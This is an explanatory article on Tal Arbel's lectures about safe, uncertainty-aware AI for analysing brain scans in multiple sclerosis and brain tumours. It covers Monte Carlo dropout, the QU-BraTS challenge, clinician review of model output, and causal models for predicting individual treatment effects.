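# Tal Arbel's public talks on trustworthy and safe clinical AI

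## Tal Arbel, her talks and what she means by safe AI

Tal Arbel is an engineer and a full professor at McGill University in Montreal. She builds machine learning systems for medical images, mainly brain scans of people with brain tumours or multiple sclerosis (MS), a chronic neurological disease whose hallmark on a scan is lesions, or areas of damaged tissue. Since at least 2019, Arbel has given lectures and interviews about what these systems need before doctors can rely on them. She argues that a system should report how uncertain its results are, that its builders should check it for bias, and that it should support a clinician's decision without replacing it.

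### Career and the lesion software

Arbel earned her master's and doctorate at McGill, according to *Tal Arbel*, a profile from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). She then held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Montreal Neurological Institute. In an undated interview, McGill Reporter's *Tal Arbel*, she recalls beginning to realize there that computer vision (the branch of AI that interprets images) could bring concrete advances in neurology and neurosurgery. She now directs the Probabilistic Vision Group and the Medical Imaging Lab at McGill.

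Arbel has been a core member of Mila, Quebec's AI institute, since 2024, according to her McGill University faculty page, *Professor Tal Arbel*. She also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post under the national AI strategy. CIFAR dates her appointment to 2020 and its renewal to 2025, while McGill lists her first term as starting in 2019 and her second as ending in 2029. Around 2020 she co-founded *Machine Learning for Biomedical Imaging* (MELBA), an online journal that reviews papers already posted on a public preprint server. She was its editor-in-chief for five years and is now an executive editor, according to her biography in *Keynote Speakers* (2026), part of the programme for AIME, a conference on AI in medicine.

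Arbel's work with the widest practical use is software that finds and outlines lesions. A company that analyses scans for drug makers has built it into its commercial product. In a trial of a new MS drug, the number and volume of lesions help to show whether the drug works, and outlining them by hand is slow, expensive and inconsistent. In a plenary lecture to the International Society for Magnetic Resonance in Medicine, reported by Ridley (2019) in *ISMRM*, Arbel said that such packages had a part in developing "almost all of the new MS drugs used worldwide". The wording is "most of the new MS drugs" in her biography in Vanderbilt University's *VISE Fall Seminar* (2020) and "almost all" in her AIME biography six years later.

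These statements come from Arbel herself or from biographies of the kind that speakers usually supply, and none of them names the company or the drugs, so an outsider would have trouble checking the figure. The software measures lesions for trials and does not choose treatments. A trial pools many patients, so random errors in single scans partly cancel out, whereas in a clinic a bad reading affects that patient directly. Ridley describes the installed algorithm before he discusses deep learning, so it may well be one of the group's earlier statistical models. Wide use in drug trials is therefore good evidence that the lesion software is practical, but weak evidence about the deep learning models that her later talks focus on.

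The partnership has also given her group scans from many trials, scanners and sites, with the lesions already marked. Engineers often lack large collections of expertly marked scans, she said in an interview with Hoffman (2019), *Predicting Multiple Sclerosis Progression, Lesion Activity With Machine and Deep Learning*. An international project on progressive MS hoped to include up to 40,000 patients, and she put the number already received at up to about 20,000.

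### What a model does with a brain scan

In the review *The role of AI for MRI-analysis in multiple sclerosis*, Falet, Nobile and colleagues, including Arbel, explain that magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) matters at every stage of MS care, from diagnosis to the choice of treatment. A scan is a three-dimensional grid of small cells called voxels, each with a brightness. On T2-weighted images, a common type, lesions show up as bright spots.

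A deep learning model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, arranged in layers. Training starts from scans on which experts have marked the lesions. The model produces its own marks, and a program measures how far they differ from the experts' marks and adjusts the values slightly to shrink the difference. After many repetitions, the model is ready for scans that nobody has marked. For each voxel, or point in the image, it computes a score between 0 and 1, and a cut-off, often 0.5, turns the score into "lesion" or "not lesion". The resulting map is called a segmentation. Other models take in the whole scan and return a single forecast, such as whether the patient's disability will worsen within a year.

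The cut-off discards information. Voxels with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 are both labelled as lesion and look alike on the radiologist's screen. The loss affects small lesions most. In the lecture that Ridley covered, Arbel said that 40% of lesions are small, from three to ten voxels, so a few borderline voxels can determine whether a lesion appears at all. This can affect treatment, because new lesions are a sign of active disease, and a doctor who expects many of them may choose a more aggressive drug.

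An uncertainty estimate is a number or map that comes with a model's prediction and measures how uncertain that prediction is. It lets the doctor tell a firm answer from one that is little better than a guess. But the estimate can also be wrong, and most of the vocabulary in Arbel's talks describes how this happens.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right. In symbols, a model is calibrated if, for every confidence level *c*,

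P(prediction is correct | stated confidence = *c*) = *c*.

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 forecasts it makes at 80% confidence turn out correct. If only 60 do, the model is overconfident, and a doctor who trusts the 80% figure will double-check too few of its answers. A calibrated model isn't necessarily useful, though. If 30% of patients get worse each year, a model that assigns every patient a 30% risk is perfectly calibrated but can't show which patients are at higher risk.

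Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A model that learned from the sharp images of one hospital's new scanner may do worse on the noisier images of an older machine elsewhere. In an abstract on Tal Arbel's profile at Mila, her institute, her group writes that unexpected noise and image corruption often lead to unreliable predictions and poorly calibrated confidence. A hospital therefore has to check calibration on its own patients rather than rely on a result from elsewhere.

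A model can perform well on average but badly for a subgroup, which is a part of the patient population defined by a trait such as sex, age or type of disease. For example, a model that always states 80% confidence might be right for 90 of 100 younger patients but only 70 of 100 older ones. It is right for 80% of all 200 patients, so it passes an overall calibration test even though it is overconfident for the older ones.

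Bias can also enter through a spurious correlation, a pattern that often appears with a disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. *The new frontier of AI and neurology* (Davidson, 2026) gives the example of medical devices that often appear in images of people with a disease. If most heart patients in an archive of chest X-rays have a pacemaker, a model can score well by finding pacemakers, but it will then miss heart patients without one.

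Arbel's more recent work uses "counterfactual" in two senses. A counterfactual outcome is what would have happened to a patient under a treatment they did not receive. Nobody can observe it, so a model has to estimate it. A counterfactual image is a generated version of a patient's scan with one feature changed, such as the disease removed. Researchers use these images to find out which features of a scan affect a model's output.

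### The talks and what survives of them

Arbel speaks often, but there is little public record of what she has said. Two video interviews from 2019 are available. No full recording or transcript of any lecture below appears to be public, nor does any record of her remarks on a panel. For most talks after 2019, the best evidence is the abstract, which shows what a speaker planned to say some weeks before the talk.

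- 28 February to 2 March 2019: ACTRIMS Forum, a North American MS research meeting, in Dallas. Her own words survive in the interview with Hoffman and in a video, NeurologyLive's *Tal Arbel, PhD* (2019).
- 14 May 2019: plenary lecture to the magnetic resonance society in Montreal. There is a news report with many direct quotations by Ridley, and a video interview, AuntMinnie's *Video from ISMRM 2019* (2019).
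- 30 October 2019: public lecture for McGill's Goodman Cancer Research Centre. The account in a student newspaper, The McGill Daily's *AI and Cancer Research* (2019), is almost all paraphrase. A notice of 13 November 2019, McGill University's *ECE Professor Tal Arbel in the news* (2019), confirms the year.
- 2020: symposium of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping. A title and one sentence from the organisers survive, in Organization for Human Brain Mapping's *Prospects in artificial intelligence neuroscience*.
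- 22 October 2020: online seminar at Vanderbilt University. Abstract and biography.
- 21 September 2021: online talk at the University of British Columbia. Abstract and biography, in CAIDA's *Modelling and Propagating Uncertainties in Machine Learning for Medical Images* (2021).
- 2023: keynote at DART, a workshop on adapting models to new kinds of data, about causal models for choosing treatments. Abstract and biography.
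- 2025: keynote at the conference Medical Imaging with Deep Learning. MIDL's *Keynote speakers* (2025) has her name without a title or an abstract.
- 20 February 2026: talk in a session on predicting brain disorders, then a round table, at a Montreal meeting on AI and health. Only the timetable survives, in AI4H's *Program* (2026).
- 18 March 2026: seminar at Stanford University. Abstract and biography, in Stanford AIMI's *IBIIS-AIMI Seminar* (2026).
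- 28 March 2026: article by Davidson for CIFAR, with a few direct quotations.
- July 2026: keynote at AIME. The title is the same as at Stanford and the abstract nearly so, which makes this in all likelihood one talk given twice.
- Undated: a bilingual English and French slide deck, Arbel, in *Building Trustworthy Medical AI Systems for Safe Clinical Deployment*. A document-sharing site hosts the 57-page file and shows the text of the opening slides. The title slide includes her CIFAR chair, so the deck cannot be older than 2019.

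### "Safe" and "trustworthy"

In the surviving material, Arbel does not define "trustworthy" or "safe", and she does not set an error rate that a system would have to meet. Readers have to infer what she means from how she uses the words.

In 2019 her word was "trust", and she meant the attitude of the doctor. Clinicians would not trust a network that missed small lesions, she told the plenary audience in Montreal, and so would be reluctant to adopt it. Her remedy was to show them where the network was unsure: "Uncertainty [estimates] build trust, and that enables faster review," in the words that Ridley recorded. The doctor could accept the confident results and look again at the rest. This is an arrangement with a clinician in the loop, in which a clinician reviews the model's output and makes the decision. Deep learning would speed up the clinical work, she said, "and not replace it".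 (The livelier version, that uncertainty throws the ball back into the clinician's court, is a paraphrase by The McGill Daily.)

Arbel began using "safe" in her titles later. In the abstract of her 2023 keynote, she promises strategies to improve the safety and reliability of treatment models, and gives the example of a model that reports its uncertainty. The slide deck includes the heading "Deep Learning Models Can Make (Potentially Deadly) Mistakes", followed soon after by slides on unexplained and biased predictions. In her 2026 abstract at Stanford AIMI, she writes that uncertainty-aware models can improve safety, accuracy and fairness, and that models become trustworthy only once researchers have exposed and reduced their hidden biases.

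Arbel's McGill University faculty page comes closest to defining safe AI. It lists fairness, robustness and explainability under trustworthy AI, and states the aim as predictions that are "fair, robust, and calibrated with precise uncertainty estimates". On this reading, a safe system behaves reliably in the clinic, serves different groups of patients equally well, and gives confidence figures that a doctor can take at face value. Some of the broader phrasing comes from her funder, CIFAR. Davidson, writing for CIFAR, calls the systems "equitable, safe and trustworthy", and CIFAR calls explainability, fairness and probabilistic outputs essential to safe clinical adoption.

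Doctors can trust a system that is not trustworthy. A confidence figure on the screen may well reassure a doctor even when it is badly calibrated, and the doctor then skips exactly the cases that needed a second look. Arbel's 2019 argument therefore depends on calibration, including calibration within each subgroup, which her later talks take up.

Arbel uses "safe" in the usual sense for her field. The *Call for Papers* for UNSURE, a workshop on safety and uncertainty in medical imaging, invites work on uncertainty estimates, robustness when the data change, and managing the risks of machine learning in clinical use. Elsewhere in AI research, "safety" often refers to preventing very capable systems from pursuing goals their makers did not intend, which is the problem of alignment, or from escaping human control. No statement by Arbel on those dangers or on the regulation of AI has been found.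 She would have little reason to raise these subjects in lectures about brain scans, so her silence does not indicate what she thinks about them.

Arbel's idea of safe AI overlaps somewhat with general AI safety research, although she does not draw the comparison herself in the surviving record. Researchers in that field also study whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted, how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data, and how a person can catch its mistakes in time to overrule it.

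## Talks on uncertainty, 2019 to 2021

In March 2019 Arbel told NeurologyLive that machine learning had plenty of room to succeed in medicine, but that "a lot of these techniques are not regularly used in the clinic". In her talks over the next two and a half years, she attributed this to clinicians' distrust of models that make mistakes without warning, and said each result should come with an uncertainty estimate.

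### One argument in four talks

Arbel discusses uncertainty most fully in the abstract of her October 2020 seminar at Vanderbilt University. Most deep learning models are deterministic, so they return one answer for each scan without indicating how certain it is. They also struggle with diseased tissue. Arbel writes that errors in these outputs reduce clinicians' trust in the models and hinder their adoption.

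Errors also accumulate from one task to the next. Analysing a scan usually takes several tasks in sequence, such as generating a missing image, outlining a tumour on it and then forecasting the disease. If three tasks each go right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three go right only about 73% of the time. Arbel proposes passing the uncertainty of each result on to the next task, so that a later model can rely less on a doubtful input.

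In a public lecture for the Goodman Cancer Research Centre in October 2019, Arbel described her group's experiments with giving clinicians confidence intervals alongside predictions, according to The McGill Daily. The reporter paraphrased her as saying that stating the uncertainty returns the decision to the clinician. The reporter added that human judgment could still provide a safety net if AI output accurately reflected the system's shortcomings.

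In its description of the 2020 symposium, the Organization for Human Brain Mapping called uncertainty "a crucial aspect for the integration and buy-in" of these techniques in the clinic. The abstract of the September 2021 talk at the University of British Columbia (UBC), published by CAIDA, repeats the Vanderbilt text almost word for word, except for the ending. The four talks are therefore best read as versions of one argument.

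That argument makes two claims, one about doctors' attitudes and one about their results. Arbel states the distrust as a fact, and neither abstract mentions a survey of clinicians. Hospitals may also leave a model unused because of its cost, the approval it needs or a poor fit with their software. And a doctor who accepts a model because it shows its confidence may not make better decisions with it. The research behind the talks mostly addresses a narrower question, whether a model's uncertainty is high where the model is wrong, as both claims require.

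### Monte Carlo dropout

The method named in both abstracts is Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step, the program randomly switches off some of the network's units, the small calculators that make up its layers, so that the network does not depend on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off when training ends.

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) gave a reason to leave dropout on after training. A Bayesian model keeps a range of plausible settings for its adjustable values, while an ordinary network keeps only one, and the spread of the resulting answers measures the model's uncertainty. Doing this exactly usually takes too much computing. They showed that training with dropout approximates it, so each run with different units switched off acts as a sample from the range.

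For a single voxel, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the same scan through the network *T* times, each time with a new random selection of units switched off. This gives *T* scores, p₁ to p_T, each between 0 and 1.
2. Average the scores. The mean is the prediction.
3. Calculate one or more measures of uncertainty from the scores.

In symbols:

Mean: p̄ = (p₁ + … + p_T) / T

Variance: V = [(p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_T − p̄)²] / T

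Entropy: H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Mutual information: I = H(p̄) − [H(p₁) + … + H(p_T)] / T

Variance measures how far the scores spread around their mean. Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when a score is 0 or 1 and peaks at 1 when the score is 0.5. The entropy of the mean, H(p̄), captures the total uncertainty about the voxel. Mutual information is this total minus the average uncertainty within single runs, which leaves the part due to disagreement between runs.

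An invented example shows the difference. A "steady" voxel gets a score of 0.6 in all ten runs. A "split" voxel gets 0.95 in six runs and 0.075 in the other four.

| | Steady voxel | Split voxel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.184 |
| Entropy of the mean | 0.971 bits | 0.971 bits |
| Average entropy of single runs | 0.971 bits | 0.326 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.645 bits |

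Both voxels have the same prediction and the same entropy, about 0.97 bits. At the steady voxel, every version of the network gives a probability close to 50%, as might happen on the blurred edge of a lesion, and more training data may not help. At the split voxel, each version gives a fairly confident answer but the answers conflict, and the mutual information is about 0.65 bits. More training examples of similar tissue could well resolve the conflict.

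The runs can all agree on a wrong answer because every version comes from one network and one set of training scans. This might happen under dataset shift, and mutual information would then be close to zero.

### Lesions in multiple sclerosis

Nair, Precup and colleagues, with Arbel as senior author, tried the method on drug trial data in *Exploring Uncertainty Measures in Deep Networks for Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Detection* (2018). The data covered 1,064 patients with relapsing-remitting MS, the form in which attacks alternate with periods of recovery, who had yearly scans over two years. The team trained its network on 2,182 scans, tuned it on 251 and tested it on another 251, with ten dropout runs per scan. The correct answers were segmentations that software had produced and experts had corrected by hand.

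Doctors count lesions, so the team needed one uncertainty value for each lesion. It added up the logarithms of the uncertainties for all the voxels in a lesion and rescaled the total to between 0 and 1. It then discarded lesions whose uncertainty exceeded a chosen limit and measured how well the network did on the rest.

Discarding even the most uncertain 2% of predictions improved detection among the remaining lesions. The gain came from small lesions, where the network made most of its mistakes. Performance fell slightly for medium and large lesions because the network made few errors on those, so the filter mostly discarded correct predictions.

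Part of this pattern comes from summing the logarithms of the voxel uncertainties. These uncertainties are mostly below 1, so their logarithms are mostly negative and each extra voxel tends to lower the total. As Nair and colleagues acknowledge, this makes small lesions appear more uncertain. However, size alone is unlikely to explain why filtering also helped within the narrow group of small lesions, so that result is better evidence that uncertainty indicates errors.

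The team compared variance, entropy, mutual information and a variance that the network learned to predict directly. The four maps differed voxel by voxel but ranked whole lesions in much the same order, so in these data the contrast between the steady and the split voxel had little effect on which lesions the filter removed.

Filtering also removes uncertain detections without correcting them. If software deletes an uncertain lesion that is real, the patient's lesion count is wrong, and Nair and colleagues show examples of this. Their result supports flagging uncertain lesions for a person to check, as Arbel recommends.

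*Novel structural-scale uncertainty measures and error retention curves* (2022) later argued that earlier evaluations of uncertainty measures at the voxel and lesion levels did not explicitly assess how well the measures matched a model's errors. To assess this, it uses the error retention curve, which tracks how the remaining error changes as a reviewer corrects the most uncertain predictions first. It also proposes measures that use the structure of a whole lesion directly, without adding up voxels.

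### From one task to the next

Raghav Mehta, a doctoral student of Arbel's, led the work on chains of tasks. His team presented it at the UNSURE workshop in 2019, where it won the best paper award, and published a longer journal version in 2022. In each chain, the later network receives the earlier network's result and uncertainty map, and during training it can learn how much to rely on regions the map marks as doubtful. In his thesis, *Integrating Bayesian Deep Learning Uncertainties in Medical Image Analysis*, Mehta (2023) reports that this improved performance on the later task in three clinical applications, though the abstract does not give the size of the gains.

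Even if no clinician ever looked at an uncertainty map, the map could make an automatic chain more accurate, so this part of Arbel's case does not depend on any claim about trust.

Engineers still use the idea. In *A voxel‐wise uncertainty‐guided framework for glioma segmentation using spherical projection‐based U‐Net*, two-dimensional networks outline a brain tumour and mark the uncertain regions, and three-dimensional networks then redo only those regions.

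The new ending of the UBC abstract is about HAD-Net. *Medical Image Segmentation on MRI Images with Missing Modalities* (2022) explains that in HAD-Net, a "teacher" network trained on every type of scan guides a "student" network that must work without the scan taken after an injection of contrast agent. Arbel writes in the abstract that HAD-Net's uncertainties correlate with its segmentation errors, which could help a clinician decide which parts of the outline to check.

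### The QU-BraTS challenge

By 2020 many groups had their own ways of estimating uncertainty but no agreed way to compare them. BraTS, a yearly competition in outlining brain tumours, offered a common test. Mehta, Filos and colleagues, with Arbel as one of three senior authors, ran an uncertainty contest within BraTS and described it in *QU-BraTS* (2021). The fourteen teams that took part could train on scans from 369 patients, and the organisers ranked them on scans from 166 others.

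Each team submitted its segmentation and an uncertainty between 0 and 100 for every voxel. The organisers removed all voxels whose uncertainty was at or above a threshold, scored the rest, and repeated this at many thresholds. The main measure was the Dice score, which is 1 when the model's outline matches the experts' exactly and 0 when the two do not overlap.

A team could cheat this measure by marking nearly everything as uncertain and keeping only the easiest voxels. A doctor would then have to review almost the whole scan. The organisers therefore also counted the correct voxels that a team's filter removed, and did so separately for tumour and healthy tissue, because healthy voxels vastly outnumber tumour voxels. The final score was:

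score = [A(Dice) + (1 − A(tumour)) + (1 − A(healthy))] / 3

Here A is the area under a curve across all thresholds. The curves show the Dice score, the share of correctly labelled tumour voxels removed and the share of correctly labelled healthy voxels removed.

Two images show the trade-off. Filtering at a threshold of 25 raised the Dice score on one image from 0.94 to 0.97 but removed 10% of the correct tumour voxels. On the other, it raised the score from 0.92 to a slightly higher 0.975 but removed 25% of the correct tumour voxels.

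The penalties changed the ranking. A team called Alpaca, which marked all healthy tissue as uncertain at low thresholds, tied for second on the Dice part alone but came seventh overall. Skill at outlining tumours did not guarantee good uncertainty estimates. Teams that tied for 13th in the main segmentation contest finished second, fifth and sixth in this one.

But the winner, Team SCAN, had found a weakness in the score. It did better when it treated every voxel it labelled as tumour as certain and assigned uncertainty only to voxels it labelled as healthy. Its method could therefore never flag healthy tissue it had mislabelled as tumour. In one case it marked tumour inside the brain's fluid-filled ventricles, and no threshold removed the error. Mehta and colleagues call this problematic for real use and say the score needs improvement.

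The score also rewards a team for assigning high uncertainty to voxels it got wrong, but it doesn't test calibration, which a doctor would need to read the figure as a probability. The experts' outlines are imperfect too. Mehta and colleagues note that annotators may be guessing at the edge of a tumour, and suggest asking them to mark the areas they are unsure about.

Only one of the twelve methods that the paper describes used Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps dropout on at test time, and that team tied for fifth place. The organisers also compared six ways of producing uncertainty on a single network design, including dropout and ensembles (groups of separately trained networks), and found that none was clearly best. *A review of deep learning for brain tumor analysis in MRI* describes several alternatives that came out of the challenge, including networks that learn to predict their own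 errors, and notes that ensembles can improve the results further. As of 2026, the dropout studies are best read as early work in a field with many competing methods. Arbel's group has since turned to uncertainty about treatment effects and to how the quality of uncertainty estimates varies across subgroups.

### Does the clinician decide better?

The papers by Nair and colleagues and by Mehta and colleagues show that uncertainty often marks a model's mistakes. Neither group showed uncertainty maps to doctors, so their results do not settle whether doctors who see the maps would catch more of those mistakes. A flag can lead a radiologist to a small lesion that she would have missed. It can also draw her attention away from the rest of the scan, where a confident mistake like Team SCAN's would not be flagged. Nair and colleagues cite an encouraging study of diabetic eye disease, in which the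 variance between dropout runs helped to choose cases for referral to experts, but the study leaves open how well the experts then handle those cases.

Referring an uncertain case to a doctor also assumes that the doctor will judge it better than the AI. The McGill Daily's reporter ended by asking when we could trust artificial judgment over a clinician's, and results from 2026 have made that a practical question.

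In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that uses language models to imitate a panel of physicians. The company announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The test included 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier preprint, explains that the physician or the AI starts from a short summary and must request each further finding or test result. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of these cases. Physicians diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

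An invented example shows why this matters for Arbel's argument. Suppose an AI diagnoses 100 patients and gets 83 right. It flags 20 cases as uncertain, and 10 of its answers on those are correct. If a physician who is right 36% of the time takes over the flagged cases, about 7 come out right and the total falls to 80. If a specialist team is right on 14 of them, the total rises to 87. In general, when a share *f* of cases goes to the clinician, overall accuracy changes by

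f × (clinician's accuracy on flagged cases − AI's accuracy on flagged cases).

Good uncertainty estimates help by showing the clinician which cases the AI handles badly, but they cannot make the clinician better than the AI on those cases.

The strongest argument for keeping the clinician is that Microsoft's study compared an AI with physicians but did not test how well a physician does after seeing the AI's answer and its uncertainty. Such a physician might do better than either the AI or a physician alone, or might defer to the AI when it is wrong. The physicians in the study also worked individually, without the specialist teams that a hospital can consult, and the cases were simulated, so the results do not show what happens to patients. The system still missed 17% of the hard cases, and someone has to identify those errors.

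Supporters of more independent AI can answer that many patients never see a specialist team, so the fair comparison for them is an individual physician. They can also point to real cases in a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Boston's Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, described in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). An OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on patients whom an emergency department had already treated. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, cautioned in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the emergency task was to offer a second opinion on the diagnosis, not to make decisions in real time or manage the patients.

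HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports another result that bears directly on uncertainty. Arya Rao and colleagues found that language models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at producing a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors use that list to keep track of what else might be wrong. A model that names the right disease more often than a doctor can still be poor at listing the alternatives, which a supervising clinician would need in order to check its answer.

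These diagnostic results don't apply directly to Arbel's brain scans. In the lesion and tumour studies, models are scored against outlines that experts drew or corrected, so a model can at best match the experts. A radiologist can also compare a flagged voxel with its surroundings, whereas checking a rare diagnosis may take further tests. The case for having a clinician check the model's output is therefore stronger for outlining lesions than for diagnosing rare diseases.

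Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, where researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones. To test Arbel's claim, a study would also need one group of physicians who see only the AI's answer and another who also see an uncertainty estimate. Researchers could then count how many of the AI's mistakes each group corrects and how many of its correct answers each group overturns.

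## The 2023 keynote on choosing treatments with causal models

Arbel's talks up to 2021 dealt mostly with uncertainty about what a scan shows. Her 2023 keynote at the DART workshop, "Towards Safe and Trustworthy Causal Models for Image-Based Personalized Medicine", was about uncertainty over what a drug will do. In the abstract, she writes that treatment choices must balance benefit against side effects, and that they rely on statistics for demographic groups and on established clinical markers. A model that learns from scans could predict how each patient would do on each drug. She adds that unsolved problems in real clinics hinder safe use, and that reporting uncertainty is one remedy.

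Arbel had been interested in the problem since at least March 2019, when she told Hoffman that her group was including treatment in its forecasts to understand "why certain people respond to treatment and others don't".

Doctors have traditionally started MS patients on a weaker drug and moved them to a stronger one if the disease was still active despite treatment, as the review *Mechanistic Insights into the Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026) explains. Some patients suffer permanent disability while the weaker drug is failing. But starting everyone on a strong drug is also dangerous. Natalizumab, for example, can allow a dormant virus to cause a serious brain disease. A model that could identify from the first scan which patients need a strong drug would spare the others that risk.

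### The effect of a drug on one patient

Let Y(1) be the number of new lesions a patient would develop on a drug, and Y(0) the number on a placebo. The individual treatment effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0), so an effect of −3 means that the drug prevents three lesions. A patient takes only one of the two over a given period, so the other number is a counterfactual outcome. Researchers therefore estimate an average:

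τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]

Here x is all the patient information given to the model, such as age, disability and the scan. E[· | x] is the average over patients who share those features. Two patients with the same x can still respond differently, for reasons no scan shows.

Randomised trials make this average measurable. In ordinary practice, doctors tend to give strong drugs to the sickest patients. Suppose these patients would develop six new lesions without the drug and three with it, while untreated patients with milder disease develop two. Comparing the two groups makes the drug look harmful, even though it halved the number of new lesions in the patients who took it. In a trial, the drug is assigned at random, so treated and untreated patients with the same x are alike on average. The difference between their average lesion counts then estimates τ(x), though only for the kinds of patient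 that the trial enrolled.

In an invented example, a model predicts that a drug will give each of two patients two fewer new lesions, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first patient and 4 for the second. If the effect follows a normal distribution, the chance of any benefit is Φ(2/1), or about 98%, for the first patient and Φ(2/4), or about 69%, for the second, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second patient also has about a 16% chance of at least two extra lesions. A doctor might accept serious side effects for the first patient but not for the second, and would need to know the uncertainty to tell the two cases apart, since the predicted effect is the same.

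### Forecasts from a first scan

Joshua Durso-Finley, a doctoral student of Arbel's, led the work behind the model she presented as the first of its kind. *Personalized Prediction of Future Lesion Activity and Treatment Effect in Multiple Sclerosis* (Durso-Finley, Falet and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 1,817 people with relapsing-remitting MS from four randomised trials. The model takes pre-treatment scans, a map of existing lesions, and the patient's age, sex and disability score, and forecasts how many new or enlarging lesions will appear between the first and second year. The paper's "five treatments" are four drugs and a placebo, and one of the drugs, laquinimod, had shown no efficacy in the group as a whole.

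The network has a shared trunk and five branches, one for each treatment. Data from a patient who took ocrelizumab trains only the trunk and the ocrelizumab branch. For a new patient, all five branches make forecasts, and subtracting the placebo forecast from a drug's forecast gives that drug's estimated effect.

The team first tested how well the model identified patients who would have fewer than three new lesions. They measured this with average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the patients and, for a random ranking, equals the share of patients with fewer than three new lesions.

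| Treatment | Random ranking | Clinical data and lesion measurements | Full model with scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Laquinimod | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Interferon beta-1a, into muscle | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Interferon beta-1a, under the skin | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Ocrelizumab | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model clearly beats a random ranking for every treatment except ocrelizumab, which suppresses new lesions in nearly everyone. But most of the gain comes from a few numbers that a clinic can collect, namely age, sex, disability, lesion volume and the count of active lesions. Giving the network the images as well adds between 0.01 and 0.08, which modestly supports the keynote's premise that scans can make treatment individual.

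The model's forecasts of the exact number of new lesions are rough. For patients on placebo, it cut the squared error on a logarithmic scale from 1.27 to 0.67. That is a large improvement, but with an error that size, a forecast of four new lesions could still mean anything from about one to about ten.

To test the predicted treatment effects, the team sorted patients into thirds by predicted benefit and compared the actual lesion counts of those on the drug and those on placebo within each third. The third with the largest predicted benefit had a significantly larger reduction than the group as a whole. The model can therefore separate patients who are likely to benefit more from those likely to benefit less, but this test cannot show that its estimate is right for any one patient.

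The comparison of ocrelizumab with placebo was not randomised. The two ocrelizumab trials compared the drug with interferon and had no placebo group, so the placebo patients come from the other two trials. The estimate therefore depends on the trials having enrolled similar people. Durso-Finley and colleagues report similar entry rules, and average age and disability were close across the trials. That similarity makes a large bias less likely, but it is weaker protection than randomisation.

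The paper also describes a tool that weighs each drug's predicted effect against a penalty for risk. The penalty is one unit for a weak drug, two for a moderate one and three for a strong one, and the doctor and patient decide how many lesions a unit is worth. Suppose a strong drug would prevent 4 lesions and a weak one 2.5. If a unit is worth one lesion, the net benefits are 1 for the strong drug and 1.5 for the weak one, so the tool recommends the weak drug. If a unit is worth half a lesion, the net benefits are 2.5 and 2, so it recommends the strong drug. Patients who happened to receive the recommended drug did better on this combined measure than those who did not. The team acknowledges that real risks do not rise in such even steps.

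Arbel's institute, Mila, describes this work more boldly. In *Improving medical image analysis with AI*, it says the model can "accurately predict the future worsening of a patient's disease" under all possible therapies. The page's figures (over 1,800 patients, five treatments, four trials) match the 2022 paper, which covered four drugs and forecast lesions. Durso-Finley and colleagues warn that suppressing lesions may have only a modest effect on long-term disability.

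### Adding uncertainty

The second half of the keynote abstract corresponds to *Improving Image-Based Precision Medicine with Uncertainty-Aware Causal Models* (Durso-Finley, Falet and colleagues, 2023). The group presented the paper at MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, and Arbel told the conference newsletter, MICCAI Daily (2023), that the work "sets the stage for safer and more reliable" personalised medicine.

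The new model keeps the trunk and branches, but each branch now returns a mean and a variance. The data covered 2,389 patients from the same four trials, with a fifth drug, dimethyl fumarate. The mean squared error on the logarithmic scale was 0.59 overall, but 0.84 on placebo and 0.95 on laquinimod. Ocrelizumab lowered the average with an error of only 0.04, because a forecast of no new lesions is nearly always right for patients on that drug. Errors were smaller for patients whose predictions were less uncertain, as they should be.

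The model calculates the variance of the treatment effect by adding the variances of the drug and placebo forecasts, which assumes that the two outcomes are independent. They probably aren't, because a patient whose disease is more active than expected is likely to have more lesions on either drug or placebo. In the invented example, the second patient's standard deviation of 4 could come from two forecasts with standard deviations of about 2.8. If the two outcomes had a correlation of 0.75, the standard deviation of the effect would be 2, and the chance of benefit would be 84% instead of 69%. Nobody can measure that correlation directly, since no patient shows both outcomes.

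The same gap makes it impossible to calculate the error in an individual's effect. The team's answer was to calculate limits for it. The lower limit is

average of (true effect − predicted effect)² ≥ (average true effect − average predicted effect)²

A trial gives the average true effect, which sets a lower limit on the model's mean squared error. If a drug prevents two lesions on average and the model predicts an average of three, the mean squared error is at least 1. But a low limit doesn't show that the model is accurate. Suppose the drug prevents four lesions in half the patients and none in the rest, and the model predicts the reverse. The averages match, so the lower limit is 0, but the actual mean squared error is 16. The team therefore calculated an upper limit too, and both limits fell as it narrowed the group to patients with more certain predictions.

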